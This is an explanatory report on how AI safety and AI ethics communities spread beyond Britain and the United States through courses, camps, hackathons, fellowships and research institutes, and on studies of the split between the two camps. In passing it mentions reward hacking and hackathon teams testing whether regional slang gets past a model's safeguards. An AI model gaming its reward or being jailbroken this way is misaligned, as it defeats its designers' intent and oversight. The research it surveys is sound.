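# How Anglophone AI safety and AI ethics communities spread abroad through fellowships, chapters and NGOs

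## What are the AI safety and AI ethics camps, and how would one tell whether they had spread abroad?

AI safety and AI ethics are the usual English names for two communities that work on the harms of artificial intelligence. The AI safety camp concentrates on loss of control over very capable systems, misuse and catastrophe, including existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The AI ethics camp concentrates on systems already in use and on discrimination, surveillance, labour, rights and corporate power. Part of this camp, Critical AI, criticises the industry's aims as well as the flaws in its products. Both camps took shape mainly in the United States and Britain. Since about 2020, both have reached continental Europe, Africa, India and Latin America through fellowships, student groups, research networks and advocacy organisations.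 It is harder to establish whether the division between them has spread too.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety camp to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might escape human control, with fatal results. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned that worry into an engineering agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, supplied early money and recruits, and a moral case for putting such work first.

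The ethics camp has more scattered roots, in critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) link its rise to when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. The camp's two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that the safety camp has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety researchers publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, and they debate on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

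If a hiring program marked down women, a safety researcher would tend to say that its designers had specified the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would tend to say that the program had copied the company's past discrimination from its records and was applying it at scale, and would want to know who chose the objective and whom it serves.

These are simplified types, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes them mainly to challenge them. The paper argues that both names are misleading, because concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position and a biased police tool is a safety problem for the people it harms. People disagree within each camp, and many hold views from both. The paper does find a real underlying disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape control. The safety camp generally expects uncontrollable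 systems to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while the ethics camp puts the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. Much of the argument about urgency and money follows from this disagreement.

### The quarrel of 2022 and 2023

The tension was several years old before it reached the general press. On 30 November 2022, Timnit Gebru attacked effective altruism in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), shortly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and brought down one of the movement's largest funders. Gebru had lost a job at Google over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and had since founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Gebru argued that billionaires had funded a research agenda that sped up the building of harmful systems while claiming to avert an apocalypse. The evidence included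 $100,000 in best-paper awards at a single workshop, and grants for recruiting at major campuses, where effective altruist chapters wrote curricula and taught classes on AI safety. Field-building, the deliberate creation of a research community through courses, groups and grants, was therefore part of the complaint from early on. Gebru's example of a better model came from outside the Anglo-American scene. It was Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that builds language technology under a licence meant to benefit Māori first.

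In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group in the safety camp, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the paper that had led to Gebru losing her job at Google. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, warned readers against science fiction "dressed up as science". Two weeks later, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The two camps argued on social media, at conferences and in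 preprints, and according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), opposing researchers also made public wagers.

Philosophers now call the main objection to the safety camp the distraction argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe it roughly as the claim that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes diverts attention and resources from the real harms of current systems. The argument holds only if attention, money and legislative time are scarce enough that one concern gains at the other's expense. Present harms must also deserve those resources more, because they are certain and fall heavily on people with little power.

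Some critics argue that talk of existential risk benefits technology firms. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, argues that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which suits technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It adds that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Swoboda and colleagues attribute a similar argument to the philosopher David Thorstad, that firms can use existential risk to look responsible while the pressure to fix present harms eases.

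The safety camp replies mainly by denying the first premise. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that society can work on both today's problems and the threat of extinction, and that dealing with the former could help to prevent the latter. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) disputed the second premise, arguing that the editors had left out the consequences of being wrong, which for a risk of extinction are very large even if the probability is small.

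One part of this argument can be tested by experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people different accounts of AI risk and then measured their concerns. Doomsday accounts raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments had more than 10,000 participants, but DIZH, a Zurich research programme, gives their countries as the United States and Britain, so they cannot show how people elsewhere would respond. They also test only individual readers. A ministry with one AI unit, or a foundation with one budget, may well face a trade-off that a reader of news stories does not. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as an open question. These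 institutional effects matter more than the effects on readers in countries where a single foreign grant can make up most of the local field.

The safety camp also has complaints about the ethics camp. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" that demands for justice or inclusion may be right yet give an engineer nothing definite to build. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that fixing today's algorithms while ignoring tomorrow's uncontrollable ones is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

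### How researchers have measured the split

Roytburg and Miller examined whether the two camps work separately. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics or security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those mainly about other subjects. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise, which gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. To study co-authorship, they excluded everyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 authors.

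The paper's headline figure is that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one camp. The rate is 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone. The overall rate can exceed both because a cross-camp pair counts once in the total but once against each camp. The three rates agree to the decimal if one leaves out every link with a mixed author, so the calculation apparently excludes those links. But mixed authors, who publish on both sides, make up 51% of the 4,564 regular authors in the sample. The 83.1% therefore describes only collaborations between people who publish wholly on one side.

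Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people would appear however the network was divided. Their stronger result is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect within five steps of co-authorship, against 21.5% under random labels. Pairs of ethics authors connect slightly less often, at 15.0%, which suggests that the ethics network is thin as well as separate.

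The split in co-authorship is real but less sharp than the headline suggests. *Mind the Gap!* does not break down authors by country, so it cannot show whether researchers in Nairobi or São Paulo divide the way researchers in Berkeley do. It also does not measure whether researchers identify with either camp. Its safety list includes "explainability" and "jailbreaking", so someone could be placed in the safety group without having heard of effective altruism. Bo and colleagues did record location in their survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers, and 91.4% of them were in North America or Europe.

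Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at something closer to rivalry, namely how a paper in one field treats the other. They distinguish four modes of engagement:

- Radical confrontation is an active effort to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement means having nothing of substance to do with it.
- In compartmentalised coexistence the two share venues and acknowledge each other's concerns, but keep separate agendas and avoid the hard disagreements.
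- Critical bridging sets out the disagreements openly and looks for problems to work on together. A typical case takes a safety technique for training models on human preferences and asks whose preferences those ought to be.

The study sampled 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers were the full AIES and FAccT proceedings since 2018, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection, enlarged with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it integrates the two. A paper with high engagement and low integration counts as confrontational, and one with low scores on both counts as disengaged.

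Most of the papers (95.4%) were disengaged from the other camp. Of the remaining 163, 72 showed compartmentalised coexistence, 59 critical bridging and 32 radical confrontation. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without arguing about them.

The model's scoring is rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they reread the disputed cases alongside the model's reasons, which is a less independent check. They also describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but what they counted was mostly papers that don't mention the other field. In a paper about image classifiers, for example, that omission is probably not a refusal.

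### Label, agenda and rivalry

A camp's label, agenda and rivalry can each spread abroad without the others. The label is a name such as "AI safety" or "responsible AI". The agenda is the problems a group studies and the remedies it favours. The rivalry is the belief that the other camp is mistaken, dangerous or in the way. A student society could adopt the agenda without the label by teaching a course on deceptive models under the name of an ethics club. A researcher could adopt Gebru's view of effective altruism from an essay without having met an effective altruist.

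Four outcomes are worth telling apart, and each leaves traces that an outsider can check.

| Outcome | Name | Curriculum or research | Partners | Statements about the other camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adoption**: a group takes over label, agenda and rivalry | The camp's own term | Close to the original reading lists and problems | Funders, mentors and speakers from that camp | Repeats the camp's view of its rival |
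| **Adaptation**: a group keeps the label and changes what it covers or whom it includes | The camp's own term, perhaps with a local qualifier | Local harms, languages or institutions added | Often drawn from both camps, or from neither | Few, or an explicit claim that the two belong together |
| **Resistance**: a group openly rejects the label, the agenda or the organisations that carry it | A rival term, or a refusal of the camp's term | Criticism of the imported agenda, or a deliberate alternative | The camp's critics; sometimes a refusal of its money | Open rejection, with reasons |
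| **Coexistence**: both kinds of group are present and neither defines itself by the other | Both terms in use in one place | Separate programmes | Separate or overlapping | Little or nothing |

Adoption, adaptation and resistance describe a group, while coexistence describes a place, so one country can show several of them at once. Coexistence here is also broader than the compartmentalised kind in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, because it includes groups that have never mentioned each other. A group that has the label and the agenda but says nothing about the other camp is better described as having taken two of the three things than as a case of full adoption.

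A group's name is the easiest sign to check but the least informative, because the group may have chosen it to suit a funder. Its reading list or research projects are more informative. Statements about the other camp are the most direct evidence of rivalry, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. Fewer than one in a hundred of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored are confrontational, even though the papers came from the communities that were quarrelling. Polite websites from a few groups in Bogotá or Bangalore would therefore be little evidence that the rivalry had not spread there. Essays, open letters, interviews and social media are better places to look, because the quarrel broke out there in English-speaking countries.

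Names are even weaker evidence in translation. Spiekermann notes that Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* each cover both "safety" and "security". In *Collocations and aviation terms*, Costa (2021), who had worked as cabin crew and taught English, saw Brazilian aviation staff and translators struggle over which English word to use. The same ambiguity affects writing on AI. The cybersecurity commission of AMETIC, a Spanish industry association, wrote *Seguridad de la IA* (2022). In Costa Rica, slides from Prosic (2025), a university programme, use the same phrase for the subject of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. A paper on protecting AI systems from ordinary cyberattacks would fit the Spanish phrase, but Roytburg and Miller instructed their language model to exclude such papers. Writers on AI safety institutes at CEBRI, a Brazilian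 think tank, resorted to glossing *segurança* with both English words.

English usage has also changed. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (February 2025), experts warned that the American and British governments were recasting AI safety as chiefly a security matter, and that a narrow reading could leave out bias. A group abroad that chose its name a few years earlier could find that the name no longer matches official English usage, even if the group itself has not changed.

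## How do AI safety groups set up in a new country?

AI safety usually reaches a new country as a course, before any substantial organisation exists there. A few students form a group and work through a reading list from abroad. Some then attend a residential bootcamp or a weekend hackathon, fewer spend several months doing research under a mentor, and a handful get a job or residency, most often in another country. Separate organisations run these programmes and many people skip some of them, but the programmes recruit from one another. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, looks for applicants who have already been involved, for example by taking a course with the training organisation BlueDot Impact or attending a university group's events.

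Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described an earlier, more American version of this path. They opened with an imagined computer science student at an American university who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the web forums and ends up building large language models at a technology company. They argued that people interested in effective altruism (EA), existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) had merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied this community through four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. If they are right, a reading group also brings newcomers into a community that already largely agrees on which questions matter. But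 because they studied the community itself, their findings can't show what happens in a city where almost nobody belongs to it.

### From a student group to a job abroad

Students in Rio de Janeiro started impactRIO in July 2023. Its director called it Brazil's first AI safety group, though one in São Paulo began at the same time. The organisers could name only about five Brazilian researchers who worked on AI safety full time, and no other student at their university had heard of the field. They had support from EA Brazil, an EA programme for new university groups, and the Condor Initiative, which ran camps for Brazilian students.

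The group taught BlueDot's curriculum on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. In 2024 it added BlueDot's advanced alignment and governance curricula. The group called these courses fellowships, although they were weekly discussions rather than the paid research placements the term usually describes.

In the reading group's first year, 26 people finished at least one course. Eleven organisers and members applied to Condor Camp and five got in. Three of eight applicants got into ML4Good, and three of nine got into EA Global, the movement's main conference series. Five more applications went to AI safety research fellowships. The group was already supplying candidates to programmes that other people ran, mostly from abroad. It was less successful with talented students who were already doing other AI research, because no professor at the university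 could supervise a safety project. The university also objected to the group's existence and for a time withdrew all support.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022 with offices in London and San Francisco, supplies much of the reading at this stage. Most newcomers start with its *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour online course on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Each of the five units has three hours of reading and writing, then a two-hour video discussion among about eight participants and a facilitator. Participants study how fast AI might advance, what could go wrong and what incentives companies and governments have, and they leave with a plan for their own next step. BlueDot presents the course as a way to start a career in AI safety and says it has trained 12,000 people.

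The bootcamps are more technical. EffiSciences, a French collective, started ML4Good in 2022. An early EffiSciences flyer, *ML for Good*, sets out the programme day by day. Participants spent most of the first six days on general machine learning: they built an image classifier and a copy of GPT-2, tried reinforcement learning, and practised attacking models and examining their internals. They turned to the AI safety literature on the seventh day and then began a project. The flyer was in French but listed the curriculum in English because most of the material was in that language.

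By April 2025 ML4Good had reached Brazil and Colombia, and its spring 2026 programme included South Africa and Canada. Its camps now last eight days, take about 20 people and run entirely in English, with a separate track for governance and strategy.

Apart Research starts with hackathons, in which small teams produce a research report over a weekend. It invites the best teams to a "Studio" of four to six weeks, where they turn their idea into a proposal, and then to a fellowship of four to six months, where they try to publish the work. Apart says each Studio participant costs about $1,000 and each fellow about $5,000. The whole program is remote, so participants can produce a first paper without leaving home. Other research fellowships bring foreign mentors to a local site. One in Cape Town brought researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's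 First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

The last step, getting a job, is the hardest to take in one's home country. BlueDot and ML4Good both advertise where their former students work, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute and the European Commission. A student in Rio who wants one of those jobs will normally have to emigrate.

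Participants pay for very little beyond some travel. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its *Condor Camp* (2023) lists $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot among related awards. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, records a two-year grant of about $955,000 to ML4Good.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed its funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organisation then about a year old. Kairos has since raised $50 million. It now supports student groups, runs career workshops and a large mentored research programme called SPAR, and co-runs a residency, so a student can go through most of the sequence with one organisation. This makes the path easier to follow, but a few people's judgement of what counts as good AI safety work can also affect a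 newcomer at several points.

### Where the label and the rivalry could travel

A new group adopts the label "AI safety" from the start, in its name and the title of its course. Students learn the agenda from the reading list. It is less clear where they would pick up the rivalry with AI ethics, because the published course outlines don't cover it.

BlueDot Impact comes closest to distinguishing AI safety from AI ethics. A list of common questions in its 40-hour course, *Frontier AI Governance*, includes whether this is "corporate AI governance or AI ethics". The answer is that the course covers frontier AI and AGI, not corporate compliance. Ethics doesn't come up again. A student could conclude that AI ethics is a form of corporate compliance, or just a different subject, but would find no criticism of it there.

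Selection probably separates people more than instruction does. In 2026 ML4Good said its programmes were for people who want to reduce catastrophic and existential risk from AI. Someone mainly worried about police use of face recognition might never apply, and participants would then agree on priorities without anyone having argued against the alternative. If the rivalry does pass from person to person, it most likely happens in conversations with mentors, at conferences and on the forums, which leave little for an outsider to check.

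Some participants object, though not always for the reasons that divide AI safety and AI ethics in Britain and America. A Nigerian microbiologist who took BlueDot's entry course wrote in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course* that discussions of AGI strategy tend to assume strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which many countries lack. The writer also found the community biased towards certain people and places, but was seeking collaborators on a mobile laboratory to detect outbreaks in rural Nigeria. This participant wanted the field to include more of the world and did not dispute its concern about catastrophe.

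### The collapse of FTX and the change of pitch

In mid-2023, Renan Araújo, a Brazilian who had spent a year recruiting students through Condor Camp, described three phases in how conditions had changed for people doing this work in low- and middle-income countries. He drew on his work in Brazil and conversations with dozens of organisers elsewhere, but warned that his draft was rough and that the countries differed greatly.

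In the growth phase, up to November 2022, money was easy to get and funders were willing to experiment. Generalists from effective altruism led many of the new projects, often without knowing much about AI. They usually presented AI as one longtermist cause among several, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This case was hard to make in countries with urgent poverty. Organisers noticed that talk of future generations put people off, and some turned to more immediate examples, such as the damage COVID had done to schools and economic growth. Araújo thought the stakes were low at this point, since few of these countries had an obvious role in developing AGI.

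The crisis phase began with the collapse of FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been giving money to longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed. Other grantmakers slowed down. Araújo believed that experimental projects, including many in poorer countries, suffered most. Young organisers there were more likely to help support their families, so some left for steadier work and didn't always return when grants came later.

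Even AI Safety Camp, an established international research programme for students and early-career researchers, relied heavily on FTX money. By July 2022 it had received $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund, nearly half of the $600,000 listed in the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* entry. Early in 2023 it asked Open Philanthropy to cover the FTX money, but Open Philanthropy declined. In Latin America, FTX's collapse also led to the cancellation of outreach across the EA community, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026), a survey of the field by a Brazilian researcher.

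The damage to reputation may have mattered as much as the money. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment in effective altruism came to light in the same months. Araújo had heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico who warned newcomers, including Condor Camp participants, that AI safety lacked rigour and resembled a doomsday cult. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that students could pick up hostility to AI safety from their own professors, even if no AI ethics organisation had set up in their country.

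Araújo dated the start of the mainstream phase to the pause letter of March 2023. ChatGPT had already made AI familiar, and Brazil's national news soon covered extinction risk. Organisers could now talk about AI directly, without first explaining the ethics of future generations at length. Projects that had covered several causes, including Condor Camp, narrowed their focus to AI safety. Open Philanthropy resumed its grants but applied a higher standard than before.

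Araújo advised newcomers to begin by teaching a small group of colleagues, to ask experienced people for criticism early, and to leave policymakers alone until they had a track record. He warned that a clumsy first approach to a ministry could permanently send officials to another interest group, and that a government told it was falling behind on AI might respond by speeding up development.

Araújo also thought AI safety was separating from effective altruism (EA). Groups' messaging separated from EA sooner than their members did. impactRIO chose AI safety as its main focus in the summer of 2023, yet it ran EA meetups alongside its courses, and ten of its members went to EA Brazil's summit. ML4Good's alumni were still gathering at EA Global in London in 2026. The separation is clearer in AI Safety México's account of a hackathon it hosted in June 2026. The organisers thanked Schmidt Sciences,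 a philanthropy from outside the movement, and credited universities, a state innovation centre and BlueDot's network. They didn't mention effective altruism, although they published the account on the EA Forum.

### Condor Camp in Brazil and South Africa

Condor Camp went through all three phases. It began in about 2022 as a search for talented Brazilian university students who might work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197 for it in June 2023 and another of $652,465 in 2024, about $954,000 in total. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* estimates all of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety capacity in the region at about $800,000, which is less than these two grants combined.

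Condor Camp took 17 Brazilians to Mexico City for its third camp in February 2024. The camp focused mainly on AI safety, with classes on alignment and governance, career panels, and projects to finish at home. Participants could also attend a Latin American EA conference. Seven of them came from one Brazilian university, FGV. Descriptions of the programme varied by audience. FGV's *Condor Camp* described the camp as an event on humanitarian problems, while Open Philanthropy described the programme as a place to discuss existential risk. When Condor Camp sought money for a South African edition later that year, it proposed an AI safety "career accelerator".

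The proposal reported that about 4% of past participants in Brazil held AI safety positions, 23% had done some research and 25% were working on community building. Two had written a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and got a class on it started at FGV. Community builders outnumbered people with AI safety jobs by about six to one. That could be a sensible first stage in a country with no jobs in the field, or it could mean that the camps mainly produced people who recruit others. Six or twelve months is too soon for a follow-up to show which.

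The follow-up survey had a 70% response rate, and people who have lost interest in AI safety are presumably less likely to respond. At the most recent camp, 82% of respondents thought it unlikely that they would have achieved similar outcomes without it. They may be right, but they could only guess what would have happened otherwise.

The South African camp in November 2024 had 24 participants. The organisers had listed possible reasons it might fail, including that the ideas would seem "too weird" and that the format wouldn't suit the country. They brought in local advisers, and when one of their own staff left, their South African partners took on more of the operations. Condor had committed $50,000 of its own and hoped to raise $25,000 more, but the funding-platform profile of its director, Carmen Csilla Medina, shows only $656 in donations for the project. The organisers reported spending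 $61,004, or about $2,500 a participant, although the items they list add up to about $66,400.

Eight participants later applied for entry-level positions such as fellowships. All passed the first screening, and two went further. Six were working on new university groups, four at Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch. Two took part in evaluations for the British AI Security Institute through a group in Cape Town.

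Condor Camp also asked participants, before and after the camp, what stood between them and a career in AI safety. The last column below is a rough test of whether chance could explain each change. It assumes that everyone who changed their answer changed it in the same direction, which is the most favourable case for the camp having made a difference. It then gives the probability that, if each of those people tossed a coin, all the coins would land the same way.

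| Barrier | Before | After | Odds by chance, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 people | 8 people | 1 in 64 |
| Uncertainty about career path | 11 | 8 | 1 in 4 |
| Lack of connections | 11 | 9 | 1 in 2 |
| Funding | 5 | 10 | 1 in 16 |

Only the change in knowledge is hard to explain by chance, and only under the favourable assumption. If nine people had lost the worry and two had gained it, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1 time in 15. The organisers also reported a 12% increase in career goals related to AI safety, which would be about three people. Their percentages imply 25 respondents, but the camp had 24 participants, so someone may have answered twice or a staff member may have filled in the form.

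A larger survey would have reduced the role of chance but still not shown what effect the camp had. The students had applied for a week on AI safety careers, so many were probably heading that way already. They also answered at the end of an intense week, to people who had paid for their food and lodging. Condor could have put the same questions, on the same dates, to a comparison group of applicants who narrowly missed a place, and asked both groups a year later what they were doing. If the rejected applicants had founded as many student groups, the camp would have added little.

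The survey still supports some smaller conclusions. Participants enjoyed the week, which they rated 4.71 out of 5. Of the 18 who compared it with similar programmes, seven gave it a middling 3, although the average was 4.06. The rise in worry about funding is perhaps the most believable answer, since participants had no reason to say it to please anyone. They may well have learned during the week how little money there was. The new university groups are better evidence of influence than the ratings because an outsider can check that they exist, though the Cape Town organisers might have helped to start them anyway.

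*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* reports that Condor Camp had closed by June 2026, as had another well-known programme, the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City. It gives no date or reason for Condor Camp's closure, but concludes that there was enough interest to start such programmes and too small a field to keep them going. Nothing on record shows that Condor Camp closed for lack of money, though its dependence on one large funder is an obvious possible cause.

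### The Global South hackathon of 2026

A hackathon costs far less than a camp. In June 2026 Apart Research and its regional partners ran one remotely and at 17 physical sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages, and they submitted 216 reports. The invitation to the site in Da Nang, Vietnam, in Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, said that the event was "not about bringing AI safety to the Global South" but about bringing the Global South into AI safety. The slogan implies that the field already exists and that newcomers join it.

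The organisers let the newcomers change the event somewhat. According to AI Safety México, the Latin American sites agreed among themselves on four tracks: technical AI safety, AI security, AI governance and responsible AI. The last is a term from AI ethics, used here at an AI safety event. Mexican teams tested whether regional slang gets past a model's safeguards and how well speech recognition copes with dialect. Most participants were students, and none had done AI safety research before. Many arrived expecting to build a product, so mentors spent part of the first day explaining what a research question was. The two Mexican sites cost about $35 per participant.

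Bogotá was the most successful site. Its main organiser was a political scientist with a full-time job who had never attended a hackathon and had six weeks to prepare. He or she used AI agents to build the website and draft much of the outreach. The weekend cost about $3,430, nearly all of it paid by Apart, and the organisers worked unpaid. The site accepted about 60 of 179 applicants, and 33 came.

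Bogotá's teams won two of the six prizes and two honourable mentions. One winning project was a dataset on drone attacks by Colombian armed groups, and the other traced which steps in a model's reasoning carry social bias. One honourable mention went to a test for bias in transitional justice, the legal process that follows an armed conflict. The teams adapted AI safety by including work on local violence and discrimination under that label.

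Sixteen of the 33 participants at the Bogotá site answered a survey afterwards. Fourteen of them said they were trying to move into AI safety work, and another already worked in it. Those 14 are 88% of the respondents, but would be 42% of all participants if nobody who skipped the survey had such plans. The organisers had given preference to applicants who already knew something about AI safety, and the survey came soon after a weekend that all 16 had enjoyed. The organiser advised readers to treat the survey figure with caution.

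"Trying to move" can mean anything from reading job advertisements to quitting a job. By November 2025 Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, but only 105 research fellows and 30 placements at AI safety and related organisations. Apart deliberately takes few participants further and considers a weekend's experience worthwhile in itself. It also admits that it tracked participants at local sites poorly, so the true number of moves is probably higher. In Bogotá the follow-up so far has been a picnic, individual conversations, job notices on WhatsApp and encouragement to take a BlueDot course. The organiser wants to do this work full time and is looking for a funder.

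## How do AI ethics and critical-AI networks spread?

The AI ethics community has no close equivalent to the courses, camps and hackathons that bring AI safety to a new country. Its funders mostly look for people who already have careers in research, technology or activism and pay them for a year or two, often to work inside a long-established rights group. Research institutes with staff in several countries also spread the community's ideas abroad. So do affinity groups, which bring people together by shared identity rather than research topic, such as Black in AI, a nonprofit that Timnit Gebru co-founded to increase the presence and visibility of Black people in the field.

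People in these networks run introductory courses, but usually in programming or machine learning. Gebru, for example, is treasurer of AddisCoder, which teaches algorithms to Ethiopian high school students, as Satyanarayana notes in *Timnit Gebru* (2026). Unlike AddisCoder, BlueDot has its students read one camp's case for what matters most about AI.

### Mozilla's fellowships

The Mozilla Foundation, the American nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has relied heavily on existing organisations. In 2020 it started the Tech & Society Fellowship with the Ford Foundation to place technologists in civil society groups in what Mozilla calls the Global Majority. In its call for the 2024–2026 cohort, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) offered up to ten fellowships of up to two years and named eleven possible hosts, mostly in Tunisia, India, Brazil, Mexico and Kenya. Few of the hosts specialised in AI.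 The others included a Tunisian arts organisation, an Indian think tank that analyses government budgets and a Mexican group that campaigns on abortion and maternal health.

Each fellow was to bring technical skills to problems the host already cared about, such as data protection or the rights of online workers. A host could therefore take up part of the AI ethics agenda without calling itself an AI ethics group.

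Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* describes a programme that again has up to ten places but now has two tracks. "Embedded" fellows join a host organisation and receive a $75,000 stipend and $25,000 for their project. "Independent" fellows, who are better known, choose their own project and receive $100,000 plus the same project budget. Embedded fellows must live in Kenya, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico, the Middle East and North Africa, the European Union, Britain or the United States. India, which had two of the host organisations in 2023, isn't on the list.

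Host organisations set the problems that embedded fellows work on. Instituto Fogo Cruzado, which tracks armed violence in Brazil, wanted software to extend its monitoring of police violence from four state capitals to all 27. Baraza Media Lab in Kenya wanted help with the effects of AI on African journalism. Only one of the programme's six focus areas, auditing AI systems, is specifically about AI. The others include privacy, climate justice and open internet infrastructure.

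One embedded Mozilla fellowship, which funds a year of an experienced person's work, costs about as much as 40 places at Condor Camp in South Africa, which offered a week of introductions. Counting participants would therefore make the ethics route look much smaller than it is.

The money's effects are harder to determine. Mozilla reports more than 200 fellows in over a decade and says that Tech & Society fellows have held technology platforms accountable in Kenya and exposed algorithmic racism in Brazil, but it provides no measure of either result. Because it chooses people with a strong record, some would probably have done similar work with other funding.

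By the end of 2023, Mozilla also counted $75 million in grants for "trustworthy AI" over five years. This worldwide total isn't broken down by country, so it doesn't show how much went abroad. Some of the African work has since ended. Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund* lists Africa Innovation Mradi, which backed projects in East and Southern Africa, as a past programme, along with the African-language grants of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of open voice data. Most of Mozilla's other grant programmes are also listed as past, so it seems to have cut back generally rather than withdrawn from Africa in particular.

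### The Distributed AI Research Institute

Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after losing her job at Google. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) presented DAIR as a place where researchers around the world could set their own agenda, based in their communities and independent of the large technology companies. Its first funders were the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations, all American philanthropies.

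The institute's home is Oakland, California, but many of its researchers come from Africa or work on it. DAIR gives these backgrounds for five of them:

| Researcher | Before or alongside DAIR | Work at DAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Raesetje Sefala | Master's degree from the University of the Witwatersrand, South Africa | Satellite images of segregated neighbourhoods |
| Nyalleng Moorosi | South Africa's national research council, then Google's Africa laboratory | Models designed around people whom developers usually treat as peripheral |
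| Kathleen Siminyu | Director of the Masakhane Research Foundation, which works on African languages | Language datasets, and licences that return benefits to the communities behind them |
| Asmelash Teka Hadgu | Doctorate in Hannover; co-founder of the translation company Lesan | Open-source tools for analysing social media in Tigrinya, Tigre and Amharic |
| Adio-Adet Dinika | Doctorate in Bremen on platform work in sub-Saharan Africa | The hidden labour behind AI systems |

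Sefala was the institute's first fellow. She studied spatial apartheid, the pattern of segregated neighbourhoods that South Africa's apartheid laws enforced and that has outlasted them. The project produced a dataset of satellite images labelled by neighbourhood type, which researchers can use to track how townships and wealthier areas change. It used ordinary computer vision techniques but was distinctive for its question, which a South African researcher pursued about her own country. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* describes three areas of work, and the project fits the first, which is to give marginalised groups data they can use to argue for change.

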